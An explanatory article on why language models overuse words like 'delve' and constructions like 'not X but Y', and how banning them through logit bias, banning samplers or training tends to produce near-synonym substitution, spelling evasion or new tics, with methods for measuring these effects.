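# Substitution of near-synonyms when language models' verbal tics are banned or penalised

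## What is a verbal tic, and when has one phrase replaced another?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use certain words and constructions far more often than people do. The best-known case in English is the verb "delve". Others include "tapestry", the em dash and sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Many readers now take these as signs that a machine wrote the text, so users and developers try to remove them by telling the model to avoid a word, blocking the word as the model writes, or training the model to use it less often.

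A model can obey a ban on a word and still change very little. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for an essay on the Silk Road and get one that opens with "Let us delve into the history of the Silk Road." If the student forbids "delve" and asks again, the new essay might open with "Let us dive into the history of the Silk Road." The forbidden word is gone, but the sentence still announces a topic without saying anything about it. In *How to stop getting replies with Ai sounded bording words?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, HMAQBL listed "delve" and "dive" side by side among the words that had become tiresome. Nothing in the post suggests that a ban had produced "dive", but a reader can evidently find the substitute as tiresome as the original.

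### How a model arrives at a word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "catatonic", for instance, may consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

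where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only three tokens could follow "Let us", and "delve" had a logit of 2, "dive" of 1 and "look" of 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. "Dive" thus had a fair chance of appearing before anybody banned anything. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X but Y" figure, adds that the model cannot take back a token once it has written it, so a habit that a human writer would strike out in revision stays on the page.

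The logits come from training, which has several stages. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on sample requests paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question where a base model might just continue the text. In preference training, raters choose between two answers, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate model to predict the raters' choices, then use its scores as a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and adjusts the probabilities directly from the pairs.

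### When a frequent word is a tic

The review *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 1 October 2026) defines a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". A single "delve" is therefore never a tic. The expression has to appear repeatedly, across comparable texts or within one long conversation, in places where the passage has little need for it.

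Frequency alone is not enough to identify a phrase as a verbal tic. A paper on kidney disease has to repeat "kidney", a transition can help a reader follow an argument, and reassurance may be what a worried person needs. The "not X but Y" construction can draw a real distinction or add empty emphasis. Counts therefore have to be compared with a human baseline, meaning human writing of the same kind and purpose.

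Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, make the comparison with a simple ratio. For a pattern $p$,

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{LLM}(p)}{f_{human}(p)}$$

where the numerator is the pattern's frequency in the model's output and the denominator its frequency in human text. This is the overuse ratio. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model. For single words they took the human rates from wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies, and for phrases from Reddit fiction and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. In the output of gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" occurred 85,513 times as often as in human text. The word sequence "heart hammered ribs", which is what remains of a phrase like "her heart hammered against her ribs" once the small words are gone, occurred 1,192 times as often.

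Ratios this large need to be read with some care. Hardly anyone in human writing is called Elara, so the denominator is close to zero and a modest number of Elaras produces an enormous ratio. For "it's not X, it's Y", the same researchers found a ratio of only 6.3 in some models. But people already use that construction fairly often, so a sixfold increase may bother a reader more than a thousandfold increase in a rare name.

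A language model can overuse a rare word far more than a common one. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts for papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and counted the words. "Results" appeared about 4,075 times per million words, compared with 1,722 in the PubMed abstracts themselves, an overuse ratio of 2.4. "Delves" appeared only 183 times per million words, but its rate in the PubMed abstracts was 0.32, giving a ratio of about 570.

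Whether a model appears to overuse a word can depend on the baseline. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote "boasts" 5.4 times per million words, about 34 times the PubMed rate. In a collection made up mostly of news text, the rate was 14.1 per million, so a researcher using that baseline would have concluded that the model underuses the word.

### Where the overuse comes from

Juzek and Ward mainly wanted to know why models favour these words. They first looked for words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024, and set aside those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They stopped at 50 unexplained words and kept the ones that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than human authors did. That left 21 "focal words", including "intricate", "realm", "showcasing" and "groundbreaking". The list counts inflected forms separately, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving"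 are four of the 21.

Juzek and Ward then considered possible causes, including that the models merely reproduce the word frequencies of their training text. Developers do not publish that text, so Juzek and Ward checked scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, which are likely parts of it. Most focal words were far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts, although a few, such as "surpasses", were not. They also found no support, in a corpus of the world's varieties of English, for the popular conjecture that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

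To test the role of model design, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share an architecture. One was the base model, and the other was the chat version, which had also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how well each version predicted a text, with lower scores for texts that were easier to predict. The base model scored 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, practically the same. The chat version scored 1.051 and 0.886. Its later training had therefore brought it closer to ChatGPT's way of writing, which suggests that fine-tuning or human feedback is responsible rather than architecture. The test cannot show that the focal words caused the difference, since ChatGPT's prose has other peculiarities. Juzek and Ward still suspect that training data and model design have some influence, though they found no evidence for it.

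Human feedback remained the most plausible explanation. Raters working quickly on unfamiliar text might take certain words as a sign of quality, and training would pass that preference on to the model. A first experiment, with 201 participants in India, was inconclusive. Participants showed no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without focal words, but when "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they preferred the version without it. Some may already have known the word as a sign of AI writing.

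Juzek and Ward (2025) got a clearer result in the follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 half-finished PubMed abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 125. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of those were also more frequent than in the human originals. Participants from English-speaking countries of the Global South, where companies often recruit raters, then chose between pairs of abstracts of matched length, one of which contained many such words. They chose that one in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings.

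That preference is slight, but the theory needs only a slight one because training adds up a great many comparisons. In pairs containing "nuanced", however, the richer version was preferred only 46.6 per cent of the time, and the paired texts may have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. Because the researchers had removed every abstract that contained "delve" or another notorious AI word, to keep the backlash against those words out of the results, the experiment supports the human-feedback account of "delve" only by analogy.

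Another gap is that the tuned Llama had gone through instruction tuning as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward set instruction tuning aside because nobody had shown that it contributes to overuse, but more recent work makes that harder to justify. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how far models agree when they have to answer with a single word. In every training pipeline with intermediate checkpoints, instruction tuning produced the largest shift towards the common answer. For one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 0.23 to 0.54 at that stage. Converging on a one-word answer is related to a verbal tic but not the same thing. Still, the finding is reason enough not to attribute all overuse to preference training.

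Constructions are less well understood than words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* identifies human feedback as probably the decisive source of "not X but Y", but acknowledges that this extends a finding about vocabulary to a figure of speech. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined the Mandarin counterpart in twelve open models taken from different stages of training. Their rates ran from 0 to 1.41 per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text and 2.38 to 8.68 in models available through developers' online services. Some of the twelve had been through DPO. Instruction tuning or preference training is evidently not sufficient to produce the habit seen in the online models.

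Human feedback plausibly contributes to the overuse of "delve" and similar words, though direct evidence for this is modest. If so, this also suggests why synonyms are so readily available, since a rater who rewards a polished tone rewards "dive into" and "explore the intricacies of" as well as "delve into".

### Five outcomes of a ban

A program that enforces a ban looks for a string, which is an exact sequence of characters such as "delve". Readers are usually annoyed by a whole tic class, which is a set of expressions that serve the same purpose in a text. The class that includes "delve" is used to announce a topic in a way that sounds deep. Suppression is any measure meant to lower the rate of a string, whether a block, an instruction or a training penalty.

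What follows suppression can take five forms. The figures below are invented, and count the essays, out of 1,000, in which each expression occurs.

| | "delve" | "delving", "dellve" | "dive into" and other phrases with the same job | "tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 300 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Real reduction | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Substitution within the class | 0 | 20 | 330 | 100 |
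| Evasion by spelling or inflection | 0 | 300 | 50 | 100 |
| Rise in an unrelated tic | 0 | 20 | 50 | 350 |
| No effect | 300 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

In a real reduction, the essays begin with their subject. "Dive into" still occurs in 50 of them, as it did before the ban, which is persistence. Substitution requires the phrase to become more common because of the ban. To establish that, an experimenter needs to run the same model on the same prompts with and without the ban. A single text containing "dive into" can't show substitution, because the phrase might have appeared anyway.

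For their first experiment, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two abstracts for each paper, one with a request to use some focal words and one with a list of 42 forbidden ones. The first abstract for a study on spinal injuries begins "This study delves into the impacts of"; the second begins "This study explores the impact of". A near-synonym has clearly filled the same slot, but the pair cannot show what the model would have written without either instruction, because the first prompt asked for words like "delves". It is also doubtful whether "explores" is a tic. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, use it, together with "investigate", "examine", "research" and "probe", as an ordinary synonym against which to compare changes in the use of "delve".

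In evasion, unlike substitution, the banned word survives in another form. In the same pair of abstracts, "emphasizing" was on the forbidden list, and the second abstract says that the findings "emphasize the importance" of blood pressure management. Another abstract used "comprehend" when "comprehending" was banned. These may be innocent uses of common verbs, but a count of the forbidden strings would miss them either way. Paech and colleagues mention a 2023 benchmark of translation systems in which small spelling changes and related word forms also got past bans. A search for word stems catches most such cases, but finding "dive into" as a substitute for "delve into" requires knowing beforehand what role "delve into" played in the sentence.

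A rise in an unrelated tic can look like substitution, because one irritating word becomes less common as another becomes more common. When Juzek and Ward repeated their count with a later model, GPT-4o-mini, "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 per million words and "underscore" had risen from 18 to 1,365. "Underscore" stresses that a finding matters, whereas "delves" announces a topic. It is unknown whether suppression contributed to the change. Juzek and Ward list deliberate intervention by the developer, raters who had grown tired of "delve" and an artefact of their own method as possible reasons. Without a known act of suppression, the change fits none of the five outcomes.

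"No effect" covers bans that leave the string about as frequent as before, and the occasional instruction that makes it more frequent. In practice, the outcomes mix within a batch of essays. A ban on "delve" may make some essays plainer, lead others to use "dive into" and leave "delving" in a few.

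## Where does the probability go when a word is blocked during generation?

The most direct way to suppress a word is to change its logit before the program draws the next token. Several language model services have offered a setting for this, `logit_bias`. The developer assigns each chosen token a number between −100 and 100, which the service adds to the token's logit. According to Microsoft, a value of −100 should ban the token. OpenAI illustrates the setting with a recipe generator for a cook who owns no pot. With "pot" banned, the recipe might ask for a "saucepan" instead, which is what the cook wanted. The same mechanism can replace "delve" with "dive", a less welcome result for a user who is tired of "delve".

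### Proportional redistribution

Blocking a token $b$ removes its term from the softmax sum. Every other token $i$ then has the probability

$$p'_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq b} e^{z_j}}$$

The blocked token accounted for a share $p_b$ of the old sum, so what remains is $1 - p_b$ of it. Dividing numerator and denominator by the old sum gives

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_b}$$

When a word is blocked, the probabilities of the remaining tokens all grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. This proportional redistribution doesn't specifically boost synonyms, because the tokens that were already most probable gain the most.

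As an invented example, suppose a model is about to introduce a topic and its next-token probabilities are 0.40 for "delve", 0.20 for "dive", 0.15 for "explore" and 0.25 for all other tokens combined.

| | No block | "delve" blocked | "delve" and "dive" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "dive" | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0 |
| "explore" | 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| All else | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
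| The three verbs together | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.375 |

Blocking "delve" eliminates the word, but the combined probability of "delve" and its near-synonyms falls only from 0.75 to 0.583, or by 22 per cent. A developer who searched the output for "delve" would conclude that the block had worked completely, even though a near-synonym would still appear in more than half of the places where one could occur.

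If the whole class had probability $C$ before the block, it has $(C - p_b)/(1 - p_b)$ afterwards. This can't exceed $C$, so a block never makes the class more likely at a single step. The decrease may be small, though. With $C$ at 0.98 and "delve" still at 0.40, the class would fall only to 0.967.

All this assumes that the program draws from the full distribution, and many programs don't. One that always takes the most probable token would write "delve" every time before the block and "dive" every time after it, so topic-announcing verbs would still make up 100 per cent of its choices. Min-p, a common filter that developers use to keep text coherent, can have a similar effect. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and "all else" consists of a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.0025 each, the filter discards all hundred,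 with or without the block. Only topic-announcing verbs remain, so the substitution is complete.

### Why the next-best word is often a near-synonym

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found the same competition while testing models on multiple-choice questions. Synonyms such as "computer" and "PC" share a limited amount of probability, so the right answer can lose to a wrong one because its synonyms hold some of that probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formalises this by treating each answer as part of a set of synonyms. A fairer prediction would compare the total probability of each set. Both papers are about test scores, but blocking a word during generation has the opposite effect, raising the probability of its remaining synonyms.

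Synonyms compete at the same point in a sentence because the earlier words largely determine what can come next. After "In this essay, we will", the model has to supply a verb, and if the essay is about the Silk Road, the verb will probably take the Silk Road as its object. The model still needs a verb like this when "delve" is blocked, and using "dive" instead barely changes the rest of the sentence because both verbs are followed by "into".

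Sometimes the earlier words predict a particular word rather than a meaning. In another of OpenAI's examples, the prompt is "Once upon a" and the developer bans "time". The model continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The most probable remaining continuation came from another famous text with the same three words. "Moment" or "day" would have been closer in meaning to "time", but neither completes a familiar phrase.

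Proportional redistribution also describes only one step, and an awkward choice at that step can spoil what follows. In the 2026 report *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, the software developer Schmalbach had DeepSeek V4 Flash edit eight AI-written articles twice, once without bias and once with a bias of −8 on blacklisted tokens. In one article, "That detail matters because" became "That details why". A trial with a bias of −100 removed every listed word, but the model then repeated the same text until it reached the length limit.

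The milder bias, −8, reduced the number of listed words only from 264 in the original articles to 180 in the rewrites. It divides a token's odds by about 3,000, which would lower "delve" from a probability of 0.40 to about 0.0002 but leave a token that starts at 0.9999 with a probability of about 0.77. Without the bias, the model copied the articles almost word for word when editing them, so many listed words probably had probabilities close to 1. Others may have remained because the blacklist lacked the tokens for the forms in which they appeared. Schmalbach ran the same model on the same articles with and without the bias, which could have shown substitution, but he counted only the listed words, so what replaced the 84 that disappeared is unknown.

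### Words and tokens do not match

A token ban is only precise when the unwanted word is a single token. If "catatonic" is split into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks "cat" itself and every other word that starts with that token, as Paech and colleagues point out. Banning only "atonic" lets the model write "cat" and then forces it to finish the word some other way.

A word may also have several alternative tokens. "Time" at the start of a text and "time" after a space are different tokens, so OpenAI's example has to ban both. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens that differ from another token only in a space, a capital letter or a plural ending. These made up 35 per cent of Llama 2's vocabulary, 43 per cent of GPT-4's and 46 per cent of Claude 2.1's. A ban on one form leaves the others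 available, and they are often the most probable remaining tokens because they have the same meaning.

*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how the text game AI Dungeon let players ban words. In its example, GPT-3 named "paris" as the capital of France when "Paris" was penalised, and wrote "France is a country" when the token "par" was penalised too. The capital has no second name, so once the spelling variants ran out, the model no longer answered the question. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a user banned the two tokens of "Hello World", asked for those words and got "hello, world!"

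Banning every variant takes a long list. Paech's *squash the em-dash*, a short program for GPT-4o, bans 54 tokens for the em dash alone. Some join the dash to a following word, as in "—and" or "—which", and others are similar dashes of slightly different lengths. The hyphen isn't banned, so the model could still use it to interrupt a sentence in the same way. At the time of the AI Dungeon account, the setting accepted at most 300 tokens in total.

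Many users can no longer try this on the best-known models. Microsoft listed `logit_bias` among the settings its reasoning models did not support. Schmalbach sent it to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the GPT-5.6 series, and all nine rejected it. He found 115 models listed as supporting it on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers, but for one of them the request was accepted and the ban had no effect.

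### Banned words in machine translation

Research on machine translation has measured how often a forbidden word returns in another form. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) studied translation from English into Czech, where most nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings. One of their two tasks was paraphrasing, where substitution is the aim. If the first translation reads "He dodged the ball", banning "dodge" should produce "He avoided the ball". The source sentence fixes the meaning, so a synonym is almost the only good way to comply.

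They tried three ways of enforcing a ban. The first lowered the scores of forbidden tokens, much like a logit bias. The second discarded candidates containing a forbidden word during beam search, which develops several candidate translations at once. The third trained a model on source sentences with a list of forbidden words attached, so that it learned to avoid the listed words.

In the second task, refining a translation, the researchers forbade every word in the model's first attempt that did not occur in a human reference translation. On a set of news texts, the model trained with lists repeated only 9 per cent of the forbidden words exactly. When the researchers reduced both the forbidden words and the new translations to dictionary forms, so that "claimed" and "claims" counted as the same word, the figure rose to 34 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the repeated words had therefore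 been missed by the exact search because their form had changed. The count is slightly imprecise because the software sometimes assigned one word different dictionary forms in different contexts.

One example, a sentence about Michael Jackson's former bodyguard, shows several outcomes at once. The model replaced the forbidden "bodyguard", a loanword in Czech, with "osobní strážce" (personal guard), and "média" with "sdělovací prostředky", another expression for the media. It changed the verbs for "claimed" and "cultivated" to the present tense and repeated "rozzuřit" (to enrage) unchanged. In another sentence, it used the alternative spelling "diskuzi" for "diskusi". In a third, it put a quotation mark before the forbidden word, which changed how the word was split into tokens, so the ban no longer matched it.

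To address this, Jon and colleagues trained a model on lists of word stems, hoping it would learn to avoid every form of each word. The share of forbidden words that appeared in a different form fell from 25 to 17 per cent, but exact repetitions rose from 9 to 22 per cent. Counted by dictionary form, which covers both cases, the share rose from 34 to 39 per cent, although the researchers present the method as an improvement. The translations also matched the reference less closely. Their BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 38.5 to 36.9.

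Harsher penalties during generation also made translations worse. In the paraphrasing task, where nearly all the content words of the first translation were forbidden, 30 per cent of the forbidden words still appeared under the strongest penalty on whole words, and BLEU fell from 46.5 to 26.8. With so many words unavailable at once, the model had to use much less likely alternatives, few of which made good translations.

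Neither count includes replacements such as "osobní strážce". The translation researchers had no reason to look for these, because a good synonym was a success for their purposes.

### The Antislop sampler

Paech and colleagues designed a sampler that bans whole words and phrases without blocking the tokens they share with other words. It works in four steps:

1. The program generates text as usual and stores the probabilities from which it drew each token.
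2. After each new token, it searches the text for forbidden patterns. "Cat" triggers nothing, but "catatonic" does.
3. When it finds a pattern, it goes back to the pattern's first token and lowers the probability of that token at that position.
4. It draws again, using min-p to discard tokens that are too improbable to make sense there.

The reduction in the third step follows the formula

$$p_{new} = p_{old} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

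where $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability by 100 and a strength of 1 divides it by ten billion, which is in effect a complete ban. If the program draws the same token again in spite of the reduction, it lets the pattern stand at that position, because otherwise it could go back and forth forever. Paech and colleagues call this soft banning.

They explain its purpose with the word "tapestry", which is a cliché in most essays but unavoidable in one on tapestry weaving. After the model has written "The art of", "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely word, "Mural", has 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. Min-p is set to 0.1, so any other word needs at least a tenth of that, or 0.00099, to remain a candidate. "Mural" is below this threshold, so the model still writes "Tapestry".

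The outcome depends heavily on the strength. At about 0.23, "Mural" would pass the filter. At 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099 and "Mural" would be about five times as probable, so the essay would probably begin with the wrong art form. In the researchers' tests, however, a strength of 0.4 suppressed about 90 per cent of the listed patterns in ordinary stories but still let them through when the prompt demanded a listed phrase three times. An explicit demand presumably gives the phrase a much bigger lead over its alternatives than "Tapestry" has in the example.

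The sampler treats "delve" differently. With the invented probabilities used earlier, a strength of 0.2 reduces "delve" from 0.40 to 0.004, while "dive" is at 0.20. Min-p then discards "delve", so the soft ban acts as a hard one. The ban lets a listed phrase through only where there is no good alternative, and a phrase that announces a topic nearly always has one. Min-p, which protects the essay on tapestry, also ensures that the replacement for "delve" fits the context, which favours "dive" unless it is also on the list.

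In tests, the sampler handled lists of up to 8,000 patterns, but generation was 69 per cent slower with 1,000 patterns and 96 per cent slower with 8,000. It matches only whole words, so an entry for "cat" ignores "cation", and an entry for "delve" would also miss "delves".

The researchers evidently expected new tics to appear under a ban. The software that compiles the lists can run in several rounds, and extra rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", according to a comment in its settings file. But in the published settings for gemma-3-12b, all 2,000 entries come from the first round and the quotas for later rounds are zero, so any habit that emerged under the ban would have stayed off the list. The sampler's reported suppression of 100 per cent covers only listed patterns and does not measure what replaced them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026)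 predicts that banning "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more frequent, but presents this as a hypothesis that would need to be tested separately for each expression.

### Banning a construction

"Not X, but Y" has no fixed wording, so a list of phrases cannot cover it. Paech and colleagues instead used regular expressions, which are search patterns with variable parts. One pattern might match "not", then up to a hundred characters of anything, then "but". They combined five such patterns and checked the text for a match as the model generated it. When they found one, they went back to the token where the match began and sampled again. In the output of qwen3-4b, a small open model that overuses the construction, the rate fell to 0.00 per 1,000 characters.

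If the researchers counted with the same patterns that they banned, a rate of zero was guaranteed. The patterns also miss similar constructions. Several of them look for a negative sentence followed by one that starts with "it", "they", "you" or, in one case, "that". These match "It isn't a tool. It's a partner" but not "This isn't a tool. This is a partner" or "She wasn't angry. She was exhausted", a form that is surely common in fiction. The patterns also miss "less a tool than a partner" and "a partner rather than a tool" because neither contains "not".

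The patterns also match sentences they shouldn't. One would match "He couldn't find the keys. They vanished", which contains no contrast. That pattern has a long list of exceptions for words such as "smiled", "took" and "remember", apparently added after earlier false positives. Each exception makes the pattern miss a few more real cases, but extending a pattern to catch more risks new false positives.

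A real reduction is still easier to imagine here than with "delve". When the sampler goes back to the "not" in "It's not a tool", only "It's" remains, and a plain statement can follow as naturally as another contrast. "It's" constrains what comes next much less than "In this essay, we will" does. Paech and colleagues did not report a count of empty contrasts in any wording, which would be needed to tell whether qwen3-4b became plainer or switched to phrases like "less a tool than a partner".

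## How can a class of tics be measured instead of a list of strings?

Testing whether a ban on "not X, but Y" has made a model's writing plainer requires deciding which sentences count as empty contrasts. "Delve" raises the same problem, because "dive into" is often a synonym, but not when children dive into a lake. Researchers can define a class by what an expression does in the text, what could replace it, its grammar, or whether the model uses it more than people do. The definition affects the result, because an expression outside the class can't count as a substitute.

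### Classes based on function

Readers can mark every passage that fits a definition, such as "a sentence that announces the topic without saying anything about it". They will catch wordings nobody thought to list, such as "The story of the Silk Road is a fascinating one", but they will also disagree with each other about which passages fit.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement on a related task in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define "slop", the popular term for low-quality machine-written text. From the answers they derived seven codes: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Structure, which covers repetition and formulaic patterns, comes closest to verbal tics. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to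 search queries. They judged whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the passages at fault and coded them. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so their judgements could be compared.

The editors mostly agreed on where the problems were. In the news articles, between 64 and 80 per cent of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. These figures overstate the agreement a little, because one editor highlighted an average of 12.6 passages per article and another only 3.7, and an editor who highlights a lot will overlap with almost anyone.

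They agreed much less on whether a text was slop. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute these values partly to the editors' sparing use of the label, and also report Gwet's AC1, a measure that suffers less when one label is rare. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, though one pair reached 0.42 on the news articles alone. For the structure code, kappa was 0.13 and AC1 was 0.15, even after three rounds of discussion about how to apply the codes.

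A tic class, such as sentences that merely announce a topic, is narrower than slop, so readers may well agree on it more often. A study of substitution would still need to report the agreement for its own definition and check whether readers overlook some members of the class more often than others. If they overlook every member equally often, the comparison before and after a ban remains fair. But a reader who knows "delve" as a sign of AI writing may mark it every time and pass over "explore the intricacies of". A ban that merely replaced the first with the second would then look like a success.

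A language model used as a judge costs less than three copy-editors. Shaib and colleagues gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini and asked them which texts were slop. Their agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was between −0.01 and 0.03. They labelled 3 to 8 per cent of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. When GPT-5 searched for one code at a time, it came closer to the editors in one respect, finding at least one fault in 80 per cent of the news articles, compared with their 82 per cent. However, on average the editors had highlighted only 16 per cent of the text that GPT-5 highlighted, and it found only 3 per cent of what they had highlighted. A judge like this can detect that an article has problems but can't reliably count them. Newer models may do better, which a researcher could check by having people mark a sample of the same texts.

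### Classes based on interchangeability

Another approach is to remove the phrase and see what else fits the gap. A researcher can give the model the text up to "delve" and use its probabilities to list the most likely alternatives. The Antislop sampler already collects such lists whenever it replaces a banned pattern. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess" could continue with "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde" instead of "Elara".

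Names suit this method because one name can replace another and leave the sentence intact. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* points out that replacing a phrase usually means restructuring the sentence. After "In this essay, we will", the alternatives to "delve" probably include "argue" and "compare", but "argue that the Silk Road spread the plague" makes a claim, so it isn't the same tic. "Explore" could continue the tic, as in "explore the intricacies of", or introduce something specific, as in "explore three routes across the Pamirs". Letting the model finish each sentence resolves that ambiguity. It doesn't help with substitutes that begin earlier, such as "The Silk Road has a fascinating history", because they never reach the point where "delve" would appear.

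The class can also be defined circularly. If a researcher includes whatever the model writes when "delve" is unavailable, every replacement will belong to the class by definition, and the ban will appear to have caused complete substitution. It is therefore best to treat these alternatives as candidates and have readers keep only those that serve the same purpose as "delve".

Embeddings offer a wider search. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word or sentence, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

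$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The researcher supplies some known members of the class, chooses a similarity cut-off, say 0.8, and retrieves every sentence that is at least that similar to one of them. This can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. However, much of the similarity between sentences comes from their subject. "Let us delve into the history of the Silk Road" may be closer to "The Silk Road has a history of two thousand years", which states a fact, than to "Let us delve into the causes of kidney disease". The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, and a lower one includes more sentences, so the researcher should fix it before looking at the effect of the ban.

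### Classes based on grammar

A program can label every word in a text with its part of speech and count recurring sequences of labels. "Delve into the history of" and "dive into the world of" both consist of a verb, a preposition, an article, a noun and another preposition, so one template matches both without anybody listing the verbs. The same template also matches "fell into the hands of", even though that phrase doesn't introduce a topic as the other two do.

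Shaib and colleagues use counts of this kind to measure formulaic writing, and there is some evidence that grammar matters to readers. Features of a text's syntax predicted the editors' overall judgement better than features of its vocabulary. With syntax alone, the two statistical models reached AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other text, so guessing would give 0.5. The predictions are better than chance but too weak to replace readers.

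A template is the obvious way to find constructions such as "not X, but Y", but it cannot separate needed contrasts from empty ones, so here too readers have to sort the matches. Wu and colleagues cite one writer on Weibo, a Chinese social network, who complained of contrasts that insert a needless negation, and another who replied, in effect, that people write this way too and that readers should judge the whole passage.

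### Profiling all output again

A researcher can also start without defining a class, by comparing all of the model's output with human text before the ban and again after it. Any word or phrase that is overused only after the ban is a candidate substitute. The "slop fingerprint" developed by Paech and colleagues could be used for this. It lists a model's 120 most overused words and its 40 most overused two-word and three-word sequences. A pattern must appear in responses to at least three prompts, so that a character's name repeated throughout one story doesn't count as a tic. "Flickered" was on the word lists of 98.5 per cent of the 67 models compared.

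Of the four methods, only this one would detect a rise in an unrelated tic, but it can't distinguish such a rise from a substitution because it only counts occurrences. It would also have trouble detecting "dive into". The software removes small words before it counts sequences, so "dive into the history" would become "dive history" and "dive into the world" would become "dive world", each perhaps too rare to make the list. The single word "dive" has so many ordinary uses that its overuse ratio would be modest.

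A comparison of thousands of patterns will also turn up some that became more frequent by chance. The highest-ranked patterns can still be fairly reliable. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, human reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the 80 leading candidates for overused opening lines in English and Spanish. The rest were genre conventions, such as "once upon a time". Such a review can find false entries but not tics that the list has missed.

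### What existing scores can and can't detect

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared 18 models on 112 writing tasks covering emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat. Each model did each task up to ten times. The overall score combines excessive length, repeated openings, uniform paragraph lengths and a count of "tells", which is weighted at 15 per cent.

The tells fall into seventeen classes. One of these, a general count of dashes, is left out of the score because em dashes have their own class. Some classes group tells by what they do, such as apologies, ritual good wishes and excitement about a product launch. Others group them by grammar, such as "not X but Y" and groups of three. "Delve" has a class to itself, so a model that switched from "delve" to "dive into" would get a better score on this part of the test.

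For a class with overuse ratio $\rho$, the score is

$$s = 100 \cdot \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\rho - 1}{2}\right)\right)$$

so it is 0 if the model uses the class no more than people do and reaches 100 at three times the human rate. If people never use it and the model does, the score is 50. Sixteen classes in four kinds of text make 64 combinations, for which Roongta and colleagues report the median score of the 18 models:

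| Median score | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| Between 0 and 100, on the sliding scale | 1 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 50, because the human rate is zero | 3 |
| None, because neither people nor models use the class | 12 |

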